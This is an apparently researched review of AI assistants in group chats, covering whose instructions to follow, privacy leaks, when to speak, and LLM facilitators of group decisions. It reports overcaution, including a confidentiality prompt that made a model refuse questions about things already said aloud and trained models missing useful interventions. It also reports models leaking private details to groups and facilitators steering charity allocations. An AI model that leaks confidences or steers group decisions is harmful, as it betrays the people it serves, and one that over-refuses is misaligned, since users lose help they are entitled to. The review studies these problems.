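Models can mostly follow authority that comes from owning a task instead of from a job title. In one variant of the instruction task, the prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task, and the person with the most authority was usually a junior employee or an intern. Three of four models did as well as before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, apparently because it gave some weight to the titles. Spelling out the rules doesn't reliably help. When the researchers gave the same four models a register of everyone's role and authority and a procedure for handling conflicts, one model improved by 7.3 points, one got worse by 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change.

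An assistant can also obey Ruth by holding back the offer, but tell her that Tomasz wants it sent today and why. Muses-Bench gives no credit for this, because its score counts only which instructions the assistant accepts. In the case of the client visit, telling Ruth would probably be enough to change the date. But Tomasz may have told only the assistant about his operation.

### What Tomasz said in private

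Research on this problem usually starts from *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) explains that these norms depend on the roles and relationships of the people involved. There is therefore no fixed list of secret facts. Tomasz's doctor may discuss the operation with a surgeon but not with Ruth. Tomasz may discuss it with Ruth but not want the client to know.

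Tomasz told the assistant about the operation so that it would keep Thursday free. That justifies using the fact to choose a date, but not announcing it to the channel. The assistant could say that Thursday doesn't work for everyone. In a team of four, even this may reveal something, because the others can work out whom it means by elimination. Similarly, if Imran's salary is the only one that changed, anyone who sees the old and new labour costs can work out his raise. Where a vague answer would still reveal too much, the assistant can ask the person privately what it may say.

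A reply to a group must also suit every reader. Ruzzetti and colleagues describe this as a grid of recipients and facts. With twelve recipients and three private facts, the assistant has to get 36 combinations right, and a single mistake leaks private information.

Researchers built 562 simulated conversations among teams of 20 colleagues. In each one, an assistant acts for one employee and has notes from earlier private conversations. A colleague then asks the assistant a question in front of the team. If the notes mention a chronic illness, for example, a good answer says that the employee can't take on extra work and leaves out the illness.

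When given no instructions about privacy, GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 49.0% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.1%. The worst of the small open models, Qwen3 8B, did so in 69.2%. These rates may be somewhat higher than they would be in real life, because every disclosure counted as a leak, even one the employee might not have minded.

The effect of the audience is clearer when the prompt states who should not learn the information. In that comparison, GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of answers to a single colleague and 26.7% of answers to the group. Six of the seven models leaked more often when answering the group.

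Ruzzetti and colleagues then asked the models simpler questions about the same conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Small Llama models had often lost track of who was in the chat. The leading models usually knew who was there, but they either misjudged what the whole group should hear or had leaked information despite answering every simpler question correctly.

Al-Ratrout and colleagues found a similar gap between tracking whom a fact is about and judging whether to share it. In their virtual room, one of two people asked the agent about the other. When the Qwen model had both people's profiles, it never attributed one person's facts to the other, but 45.3% of its answers contained something the other person had not said in the conversation. Many of these facts were harmless, such as a liking for television, so the result is stronger evidence that the model tends to use whatever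 information it has than that it causes harm.

### Keeping the fact and withholding it

Instructions can reduce leaks, but they also make the assistant less useful. The strictest instruction that Ruzzetti and colleagues tried cut GPT-5.5's leaks from 49.0% to 9.3%, while the share of useful answers fell from 82.0% to 65.8%. A prompt that took the model through the privacy question step by step resulted in slightly more leaks (12.9%) but also more useful answers (71.9%).

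Al-Ratrout and colleagues found that instructions to protect confidentiality can make a model less useful. They told the Qwen model that each profile was confidential and that it should say it didn't know when asked about anything unsaid. Disclosures fell from 47.5% to 8.8% on questions about unsaid facts, but the model also stopped answering most questions about things the other person had already said aloud. A milder instruction, to use only what people had said aloud, preserved most of those answers and roughly halved the disclosures.

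*Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose such details. An agent that learns norms from its group could also learn that such details may be shared, even if the person whose secret it holds has never accepted that norm.

A developer can also keep information from reaching the model. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which an assistant searched a shared memory and retrieved entries belonging to someone else. Using separate stores, filtering by owner, or checking each retrieved entry was enough to prevent this. These safeguards don't depend on the model's judgement or on how hard a user pushes for the information.

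Privacy checks have to address the right risk. *GroupGPT* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to rewrite names and other identifying details before sending the chat to a larger model in the cloud. This protects the group's privacy from the cloud provider, but it doesn't determine what members may learn about one another.

Filters work best when the assistant doesn't need the information. A filter can keep a salary file that only Ruth may see out of every answer to Hanne. Tomasz's operation on Thursday is harder to filter, because the assistant has to know about it to avoid booking the visit for that day. If a filter hid the operation from the assistant, nobody would learn about it, but the assistant would book the visit for Thursday.

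## When to speak and when to stay silent

An assistant that knows what it may say and to whom still has to decide when to say it, if at all. This rarely comes up with a single user, because each message is a cue to answer, but in a group, people write most messages to each other.

Suppose the assistant in the planning chat knows that the mountain town's cable car closes for repairs in May. Ruth mentions the town while Imran and Tomasz are still comparing dates. The closure is relevant because Ruth has just named the town, but mentioning it is useful only if the friends don't already know and it could change their plans, as it could for Hanne, who has a bad knee. Even then, it may be too early to speak. If the friends settle on June, the closure won't affect them, and a message now would only interrupt the discussion of dates. If they settle on May, the assistant needs to tell them before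 Ruth pays for a cabin.

### Now or later

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described the decision for a program called LookOut. It read each email that its user opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It then had to decide whether to open the calendar unasked:

value of acting = p × (value if help is wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if it isn't)

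The value of not acting is calculated the same way, and the program should act when p, the probability that the user wants help, is above the point where the two values are equal. If helping is worth 6 more than not helping when the user wants help, and 3 less when the user doesn't, that point is 3 / (3 + 6), or one in three. LookOut could also ask the user when p was in the middle range.

These formulas compare acting with not acting. Horvitz separately advises designers to consider deferring an action until it will distract less. In a group chat, waiting is often the main alternative to speaking, because an assistant that stays silent now can usually still speak later. Suppose that mentioning the repairs now is worth 4. If the assistant waits, there is a 60% chance of a moment worth 9 and a 40% chance that it misses its opportunity, which is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so the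 assistant should wait, although speaking now would do some good. It should speak now if the chance of the better moment is below 4/9, or about 44%.

The assistant faces the same choice again after every message:

value of the situation now = the larger of (value of speaking now) and (expected value of the situation after the next message)

The second term is hard to estimate because it requires predicting where the conversation will go. Waiting can also turn out well without the assistant ever speaking, for instance if Hanne looks up the cable car herself.

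### Asking the people who were there

To test how well models choose when to speak, researchers need to know when a group would have welcomed a message. Transcripts don't contain this information, so Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked the participants. Their benchmark, PITCH, is built from 35 text conversations among 89 researchers, students and others, who talked in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes. The groups discussed a research question in 21 of the conversations and planned a trip or an event in the other 14.

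Afterwards, participants reread their conversations and wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as a train time or a finding from a paper. Group members then independently marked the best turn for each message and the range of turns where it would have been acceptable, or said that it should not appear at all. They could revise their answers after seeing the others', but they kept 85% of the best turns they revisited. This produced 1,091 judgements.

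The message is fixed, so a model doesn't have to find the information or phrase it. Only 44 of the judgements were that a message should not appear, so PITCH tests when to speak much more thoroughly than whether to speak.

The participants all chose the same best turn for only 30% of the messages, and for one message in ten their choices were 19 or more turns apart. They tended to agree when a message had an obvious place, such as after somebody asked what the bus cost. But a suggestion about snacks fit both when food first came up and when the conversation returned to it much later. Both answers are reasonable, and a turn halfway between them might suit none of the participants.

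Wang and colleagues therefore count a placement as matching if it falls on any participant's best turn, rather than averaging the answers. They also count how often placements fall within at least one participant's acceptable range, and how often they fall within every participant's. The last measure covers only the 296 messages for which the ranges overlap.

The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations, most of them with and without extended reasoning. In the live version, a model sees the conversation one turn at a time and chooses whether to insert the message now. Once it inserts the message, it can't move it. In another version, it can see five turns further ahead, and in a third, it sees the whole transcript and picks a place for the message. People who had not been in the conversations also did the live version.

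| Who decided, and with what in view | Someone's best turn | Someone's range | Everyone's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| A turn picked at random | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

Models are good at recognising where to speak when they know how the conversation went, but not while it is still going on. When they had to decide live, 46.4% of their messages came before anyone's acceptable range began, and only 1.0% came after every range ended. On average, they spoke 27% of the way through the conversation, while participants placed the messages 49% of the way through.

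### Why the models speak too early

Judging by their written reasoning, one cause may be that the models mostly treated a relevant message as a timely one. Wang and colleagues had another model sort 4,349 of these reasoning traces by the reason given for speaking. In 92.8%, the only reason was that the message fitted the current point in the conversation. The models considered waiting in just 0.14%, or about six traces. The prompt may have encouraged this, since the models were asked whether to insert the message now and were not told that a better moment might come. The researchers have yet to test other wordings.

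Another likely cause is that the live task ends at the first yes, so the chance of speaking too early grows with each unsuitable turn. A model that wrongly says yes at 5% of unsuitable turns has a 64% chance of speaking too early if 20 such turns come before the first suitable one. This would affect people too, and 39.7% of the outsiders' placements were too early.

It is less clear that people are better at this than models. Wang and colleagues give the outsiders' sample as 192 placements in one passage and 331 in another, and with either number a gap of less than five points could be chance. They also excluded outsiders who seemed to pick the first available turns without reading, which removes some early placements from the human data only. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched someone's best turn 32.8% of the time, more often than the outsiders did.

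The participants also made their choices after seeing the whole conversation, so some of those choices may have been impossible to predict while it was happening. Since nobody inserted the messages into a live conversation, PITCH can't show whether a well-timed message improves the discussion.

### A symbol for silence

A language model produces some output every time a program calls it, so developers who want it to stay silent need an output that means silence. In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce a single reserved symbol for this. They had Llama 3 8B turn questions from Yahoo! Answers into discussions among two to six people. In each discussion, an assistant speaks exactly once, after someone has given it a reason to, for example by getting a fact wrong. The researchers then trained the same model to write the assistant's message and to produce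 the symbol at the other turns.

At turns where silence was right, the model stayed silent 81.7% of the time before training and 96.6% afterwards. This measure leaves out turns where the model should have spoken, so a model that never spoke would score 100%. If errors are independent, a model that is right 96.6% of the time has about an even chance of interrupting at least once in 20 such turns.

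Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, measured both kinds of error. They generated 16,000 discussions in a similar way, with more variety in tone and style, and told the generating model to have the assistant speak one to three times in each. The false interruption rate is the share of turns calling for silence at which the model speaks. The missed intervention rate is the share of turns calling for a message at which it stays silent. Speaking is right at about 14% of the turns, which allows a conversion into messages per 100 turns:

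| Llama 3.1 8B | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Warranted messages | Unwarranted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.1% | 12.8% | 12 | 63 |
| Trained on examples | 4.4% | 52.1% | 7 | 4 |
| Then trained by reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% | 11 | 20 |

Training on examples made the model much quieter, but it then missed half its opportunities to speak. Reinforcement learning recovered most of them, which Nama and colleagues describe as correcting excessive caution. But per 100 turns, the model sent about 5 more warranted messages and interrupted about 16 more times. This is an improvement only if missing a useful message is more than three times as bad as an interruption, which depends on the group.

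The shift more likely came from the training batches than from the reward. The researchers balanced the batches so that half of the examples called for a message, instead of 14%. The reward gives credit for correct decisions and for messages that come slightly early, but it also includes an extra penalty for false interruptions, which should make a model quieter.

In a separate test, the researchers trained models to write the message instead of a symbol for speaking. The same Llama model then missed 77% of its opportunities to speak. Separating the decision to speak from writing the message seems to help, at least with models of this size.

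### Scoring private thoughts

Both methods use the text of the conversation to learn when to speak and when to stay silent. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, argue that the text often doesn't determine who should speak next. In the group chats they studied, people addressed about 5% of messages to one person and left the rest open to anyone. GPT-4o named the next speaker correctly 69.7% of the time after a message to one person, but only 12.1% of the time after an open message, which is no better than guessing.

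Liu and colleagues' agent writes private thoughts during the chat and rates its motivation to express each one. The criteria, such as relevance and whether the thought fills a gap in what people know, come from interviews with 24 people about when they speak and when they hold back. The agent joins in when a thought scores highly enough and the moment is socially suitable. More than 82% of the time, participants preferred it to a system that predicted the next speaker and then wrote in a fixed persona. This is a fairly low bar, because the next speaker is close to unpredictable.

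In *Beyond What to Say*, Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Werewolf, a game in which players try to expose hidden opponents through discussion, and found no clear advantage. Silence is risky in Werewolf because it can look suspicious. Their agents rated each thought from 1 to 5. They always spoke when addressed, but otherwise needed a score of 4.0 when the floor was open and 4.3 when another player was expected to answer. Agents in the comparison system spoke at random 30% of the time when the floor was open.

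Ten raters each watched six games, 60 in all. The scored version had higher average ratings on all six questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four raters preferred the random version, three preferred the scored one, and three had no preference. Raters often complained that agents in the scored version didn't answer questions they were asked. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that the agents took too long, because each decision needed five calls to the language model instead of two.

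A score with a fixed threshold also doesn't account for the value of waiting. One of Tanaka and colleagues' criteria is whether now is the right time, but the agent never compares speaking now with speaking later. It voices a thought that scores 4.0 even if the same thought would score 5.0 two messages later.

### Giving people time to correct themselves

In *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026), an agent takes part in spoken video meetings about a document that it receives beforehand. After each turn, one call to a small language model checks whether somebody has misstated or is missing a fact that the document can settle. Another call checks whether the participants have since corrected the problem. The system's rules normally let the agent speak only after it has detected the same unresolved problem twice, which gives people a chance to catch it first.

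Even then, it waits for two seconds of silence. It stops if someone talks over it, and in a test with 54 deliberate interruptions it did so 51 times, typically within half a second. It also has to tie what it says to a sentence in the document, which it can show on everyone's screen.

Oh and colleagues first tested the decision rules on synthetic discussions of 180 research papers with 4,320 planted events. They paired events that called for speech with events that began the same way but that the speakers resolved themselves. Jarvis responded to 91% of the questions that nobody answered and 77% of the errors that nobody corrected. It stayed silent 97% of the time when the speakers had resolved the matter. When the researchers removed the waiting and the check for corrections, it stayed silent in only 16% of the cases where speakers corrected themselves.

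The waiting rule makes a large difference in this test, but the test suits the rule. The synthetic speakers always either correct an error two turns later or keep repeating it for two turns, while real people are less regular.

The live test involved 23 people in 14 Zoom sessions. In each session, the group discussed one of two papers, and one person made deliberate mistakes from a list. Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times, 139 of them within two turns of the problem. Its planned comments matched the paper fully in 148 cases and partly in 15. The remaining one was wrong, but it never reached the participants.

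| What happened in the meeting | Total | Jarvis acted | People corrected or answered it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 84 | 52 | 10 |
| Unplanned errors | 32 | 19 | 4 |
| Questions and admissions of not knowing | 107 | 84 | 5 |

The remaining cases went unresolved, so most of Jarvis's failures came from staying silent. The small numbers in the last column don't show that waiting is useless, because someone reading out a planted error has little reason to correct it, and once Jarvis has spoken, nobody can know who else would have. Participants also tried an eager setting, in which Jarvis spoke after one detection, and a patient one, in which it needed three. Their ratings showed no clear preference.

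For misstated facts, a short, fixed wait is probably a good approximation of the best time to speak. A correction loses value quickly once people start to build on the error, so an agent gains little by holding it back for long. The repairs to the cable car are different, because the best moment to mention them may come thirty messages later or not at all.

### What synthetic conversations can teach

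Synthetic conversations can teach a model that silence is an option. Before training on them, Llama 3.1 8B interrupted at 73% of the turns where it should have stayed silent, and afterwards it interrupted at 4%. Synthetic conversations also allow controlled comparisons like those in the Jarvis test, which would be hard to stage with real groups.

Synthetic discussions are much less suited to teaching when to wait. Both groups that trained models on them told the generating model to write a clear trigger for the assistant's message, so the best time to speak in these discussions is usually as soon as the message becomes relevant. The PITCH participants often wanted the message later than that, and the models' most common mistake was to speak as soon as it was relevant. Training on such data might therefore reinforce that mistake.

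The labels have a related weakness. They show where a language model put the assistant's message when it wrote the scene, and there was no real participant to welcome the message or find it annoying. Patel and colleagues and Nama and colleagues tested their models on more conversations from the same generators, so the high scores may partly measure how well a model has learned the generator's patterns. Running a model trained on When2Speak through PITCH's live task would be a fairly easy way to test this.

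A better synthetic data set could include messages that become relevant several times, or that the group turns out not to need. But somebody would still have to decide which moment was best, and PITCH suggests asking the participants in real conversations. Its 35 conversations are too few to replace the synthetic data, but they could be used to check it.

### Speaking only when addressed

Given these difficulties, developers could have the assistant speak only when asked. People would know what to expect, and the assistant would never interrupt a discussion of dates with news about a cable car. In Horvitz's terms, this rule sets the threshold so high that only an explicit request passes. The rule is reasonable where interruptions are especially unwelcome and the assistant rarely knows anything the group lacks, as in a chat among friends.

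The main loss is help that nobody knows to ask for. The people who made unplanned errors in the Jarvis sessions presumably believed what they were saying, so they had no reason to ask whether it was true. Nobody on Amina's team would ask the assistant about a failed seal test they had never heard of.

It is hard to say how often such moments arise. In When2Speak, 86% of the assistant's messages come without anyone addressing it by name, but the researchers had told the model that generated the conversations to avoid having people address the assistant. The figure is therefore weak evidence that an assistant limited to direct requests would miss most of its chances to speak. The chats that Liu and colleagues studied are better evidence that people mostly speak without an invitation, but an assistant doesn't have to take part as a person would.

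An agent also has options between silence and interruption. Instead of acting, LookOut could show a small red check mark, which the user could ignore. Jarvis has a mode in which it raises its hand on the screen and speaks only when someone calls on it. This leaves much of the timing to people, who have a better idea of where their conversation is going. Ten of the 23 participants preferred this mode, five preferred direct speech, and eight said it depended. They always tried direct speech first, which may have influenced their answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that in written chats with threads, an assistant could wait briefly and then attach its message to the earlier point where it belongs.

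A reasonable default would be for an agent to answer when addressed, raise a hand for most other things, and speak up unasked only when the group is about to act on a serious mistake. That exception matters because a raised hand works only if somebody responds to it. In the Jarvis sessions, participants typically gave permission after 6.5 seconds, but one wait lasted more than two minutes, and nine interventions expired because nobody called on Jarvis in time. A team that didn't want to hear about the failed seal could also ignore the raised hand until the pump had shipped.

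## Helping a group decide without steering it

An assistant can tell Amina's team that the seal failed its last test, or it can ask whether anyone has seen the latest results and leave the answer to Amina. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) calls telling the team a content intervention, because it adds the speaker's own information, judgement or recommendation. Asking the question, keeping time, summing up and drawing out quiet members are process interventions, which change how the discussion runs. A *facilitator* is a participant who guides how a group discusses without supplying the answer, so facilitators work mainly through process.

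Good facilitation often changes the decision. If the question gets Amina to speak, the team may postpone the pump. An agent's *influence* is the difference between what a group decides with the agent and what the group would have decided without it. *Steering* is a narrower term for a shift in the decision that the agent causes and the members don't choose.

Suppose the assistant in the planning chat asks Hanne what she thinks, she mentions her knee, and the friends choose the coast. The assistant has influenced the decision, but the friends changed their minds for a reason they could all weigh. Now suppose the assistant happens to list the mountain town first in every summary, and the friends come to prefer the mountains because they keep reading about them first. This is steering, even if unintended, because the friends never chose to give the mountains that advantage.

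We can't observe what a group would have decided without the assistant, so researchers randomly assign many groups to have a facilitator or not and compare the average results. This measures the facilitator's influence, but whether that influence is steering depends on how it came about, which is harder to find out.

### A choice that depends on everyone's facts

To test whether a facilitator improves decisions, researchers need a decision with a right answer. They often use a *hidden profile task*, in which the best option shows only if members pool facts that each holds privately. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had groups of three choose one of three candidates for a faculty post. Each candidate has ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the participants know that the best candidate is the one with the most exceptional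 ratings. These are the exceptional ratings and the people who can see them:

| Who sees them | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Citations | Publications | Service, conferences |
| Only member 1 | Mentorship, teaching | – | – |
| Only member 2 | – | Funding, interdisciplinarity | – |
| Only member 3 | Collaborations | – | Research coverage |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

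Candidate A is the best, but only member 1 starts out thinking so. Member 2 can see three exceptional ratings for B and one for A, and member 3 can see three for C and two for A. If they voted immediately, each candidate would get one vote.

Discussion doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each member argues for their own favourite and mentions only the ratings that support it. The group then knows of three exceptional ratings for each candidate, so the candidates are tied. A's rating for collaborations would break the tie, but only member 3 has it, and member 3 doesn't mention it because they are arguing for C.

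Real groups often get stuck this way. According to Alsobay and colleagues' summary of earlier research, people tend to discuss what everybody already knows and to mention private facts mainly when these support the option they prefer.

### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues ran the largest of three recent randomised trials of facilitation by language models, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Five people chatted by text for ten minutes about which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, each worth 1 point if good and −1 if bad, for a total of 6 for Eldoron, 2 for Myloria and 0 for Cragnio. But each member's sheet listed only some of the facts, and on it Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five started out wrongly favouring Myloria.

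Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message at the start that encouraged them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. Neither had any information about the cities, and both had the same core instructions, to make sure everyone was heard and to track pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

| Share of groups | No facilitator | One message | A person | GPT-4o |
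|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned, if counted, favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, without needing more messages. This was probably because the model called on people. It addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, who were ordinary participants, not professionals.

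The groups' decisions did not improve. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. On these figures, a rough 95% interval for the effect of GPT-4o runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

The middle row helps explain why. Even without a facilitator, 60% of groups mentioned enough facts for a simple count to favour Eldoron, but only 31% chose it. The extra facts that GPT-4o drew out barely changed the result of such a count, and they didn't change how people used the facts. Points for Myloria were almost twice as strongly linked to the final choice as points for Eldoron, perhaps because everybody initially preferred Myloria.

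### A facilitator that raised the success rate

Córdova and colleagues had a clearly better result with their hiring task. They randomly assigned 414 people to 138 groups, 46 in each of three conditions. Some groups had no facilitator, some had one that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a facilitator that wrote only to them.

The facilitators were based on GPT-5. After new messages, one call to the model scored from 0 to 100 how helpful each of three interventions would be at that point: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. If the highest score was above 70, another call wrote the message. The facilitators could learn the candidates' ratings only through the chat, so they could not know from the start who was best.

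Members voted separately at the end, and each earned a bonus if all three had voted for the best candidate. This happened in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%) and in 26 of the 46 groups with each kind of facilitator (56.5%). With both kinds combined, a rough 95% interval for the gain is 7 to 41 percentage points.

These facilitators did not know the answer, but they were still involved in the substance of the discussion. Their instructions listed which attributes were private, and the shared facilitator's instructions also said who held each one, so it could work out whom to ask about what. The model summary in the instructions counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, and that count determines the best candidate. When playing devil's advocate, the facilitator had to give strong reasons for a rival candidate, which is a content intervention because it argues for an option.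 More than half of the participants with a private facilitator and three quarters of those with a shared one saw at least one devil's advocate message.

### Better judgement or only more agreement

A group in this trial could fail either by agreeing on the wrong candidate or by not agreeing at all. Its success rate is therefore a product:

share of successful groups = (share that were unanimous) × (share of unanimous groups that were right)

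The number of unanimous groups in each condition follows from the odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report:

| Out of 46 groups | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

About 20 of the 24 points gained came from groups agreeing more often. If the facilitators had made groups unanimous more often but left their accuracy at 65%, the success rate would still have risen from 33% to 52% with private facilitators and to 54% with a shared one.

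However, most of the added agreement was on the right candidate. With private facilitators, there were 14 more unanimous groups than without, and 11 more that were right. If the extra groups had chosen at random, only about five of them would have been right. But many of the divided groups may already have had two members voting for A, so that only the third had to be persuaded. Comparing individual votes or majority decisions across the conditions would show how often this happened.

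Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group could tell that candidate A was ahead from their own sheet and what others had written. At least two members could do so in 18 groups without a facilitator, 13 with private facilitators and 23 with a shared one. Private facilitators raised the success rate even though the decisive evidence reached fewer people than in the control groups, so better judgement is unlikely to explain their gain. Groups with a shared facilitator may have judged somewhat better as well as agreed more, since they revealed 2.3 private attributes of candidate A on average, against 1.7 without a facilitator.

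The value of greater agreement depends on the decision. It helps a committee that can make an offer only if everyone consents. But a committee that can take a majority vote or interview the candidates again may be better off divided than unanimously wrong, because division is a sign that something is unresolved. The number of unanimously wrong groups rose from 8 to 11 and 12 with facilitators, though an increase this small could be chance.

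### Moving money without changing agreement

Many decisions have no right answer to score a group against. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide a budget among three charities from a list of nine. The money was real, $7,200 in total, and groups that agreed more closely had more say in where it went. Each group completed three rounds, each with a five-minute discussion under a different condition, and the order of the conditions was random.

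There were two studies, with 879 participations in all. In the smaller one, 68 groups tried facilitators based on three different models. In the larger one, 225 groups had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for common failures of discussion and stepped in. For example, it asked for reasons when a group agreed too soon. Both facilitators in the larger study were based on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

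Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which researchers measured by how similar the members' preferred splits were. The typical group ended its discussion with the highest possible agreement score, which left little room for improvement.

But the facilitators did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower when the facilitator looked for failures, and 3.8 points lower when it summarised, than when there was no facilitator. The analysis was exploratory and involved 18 comparisons (nine charities and two facilitators), so some differences could have appeared by chance. But both of these had p-values below 0.001, which would meet the threshold of about 0.003 set by a strict correction.

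From reading the conversations, Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators made unusual splits suggested by one member look more legitimate by repeating them. This is plausible, but the larger shift should then have come from the facilitator whose main job was summarising, and it came from the other one. Both facilitators moved money away from the same charity, so the model they shared may itself have been biased. Running the same instructions on another model, with unfacilitated rounds for comparison, would test this.

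Parisi and colleagues call the shift algorithmic steering. The members all had the same information about the charities, so the facilitators can't have drawn out facts that only some members knew, as they could in the hiring task. But a facilitator that asks for reasons may lead people to reconsider an allocation they can't justify, and they might approve of that. The trial therefore shows that the facilitators influenced the allocations, and steering is the more likely explanation but not the only one.

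### Feeling included and taking part

Participants preferred having a facilitator to having none, and many said this was because it made sure everyone was heard. But participation hardly changed. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality by the variance in the number of messages that the three members wrote, which was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the one that summarised and 2.1 with the one that looked for failures. People also wrote slightly less with a facilitator, about 14 messages per round instead of 15.

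Parisi and colleagues describe this as an illusion of inclusion. The evidence that people felt more included is weaker than that phrase suggests, because it comes from the reasons people gave for preferring a facilitated round. After every round, participants also rated how heard and understood they had felt, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. Counting messages is also a rough measure, because if a facilitator repeats Hanne's point and the others respond to it, she has more of a say even though she has written no more.

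In the city task, participation was more equal with GPT-4o by one measure. Everyone contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of those without a facilitator. But an agent's attempts to include people can also make them feel worse. Some participants welcomed being called on, while one felt pressured, "like it singled me out".

### Why the trials had different results

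The trials differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain their results:

| | City task | Hiring task | Charity task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (larger study) |
| Group size | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Discussion | 10 minutes | At least 5 minutes | At most 5 minutes |
| Intervention | Prompts and tallies every 90 seconds | Summary, nudge or counterargument when rated helpful | Summaries, or questions after signs of a failure |
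| Members' first choices | All for the same wrong city | One for each candidate | Often similar |
| Success | Majority for the best city | Unanimous vote for the best candidate | More similar splits |

The contrast between the city and hiring tasks is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the rough intervals for the two effects don't overlap. GPT-5 may have been a better facilitator than GPT-4o, and three people are easier to keep track of than five. The kind of intervention probably mattered as well. The city groups shared an early favourite, a problem that a devil's advocate is designed to address, but their facilitator wasn't told to play one. More time doesn't seem to be the solution, because the city groups had the longest discussions.

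The rule for a good decision was also clearer in the hiring task. Participants had to show they understood it before starting, and then only had to count. Groups in the city task had to judge for themselves how much high humidity or friendly residents should matter.

Two further differences fit the pattern especially well. Every hiring group had one member who favoured the right option from the start, whereas no city group did. The hiring groups also had far more room for agreement to increase, since only half of them were unanimous without a facilitator, while 254 of the 281 city groups reported a unanimous decision and most charity groups ended in nearly full agreement. If facilitators mainly help people agree, they should make the greatest difference in the hiring task, as they did. The comparison isn't exact, because members of the city groups reported what their group had decided, while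 members of the hiring groups cast their own votes.

We can't learn much from any of these trials about a team like Amina's, because the participants were strangers who met only once. They had no senior colleagues to defer to and no reason to protect anyone's feelings.

### A machine for writing common ground

The best-known earlier attempt doesn't facilitate a conversation at all. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that writes a statement for a group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Its users, typically in groups of five, never talk to each other. Each writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the system then works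 in four steps:

1. A language model writes many candidate statements that might express common ground.
2. Another model, trained on people's past rankings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the winner.
4. The members criticise a winning statement in private, and the models repeat the process with the criticisms added.

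In most of the experiments, the members themselves also ranked several of the statements. The voting rule prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. It uses only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. An earlier version of the system used welfare functions instead, ranging from the utilitarian sum to maximin.

People preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were participants who had some training and could earn a bonus. Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference in size between the two sides, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine, but not after they only read and rated each other's opinions. It rose similarly when groups preferred a human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more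 than the AI.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, 29% of members were in the minority. In an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

Opinions seem to have moved in a common direction. In an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues checked whether opinions moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This is some evidence against steering, but a weak link could go undetected in a sample of this size, and the assembly had no comparison group that didn't use the machine.

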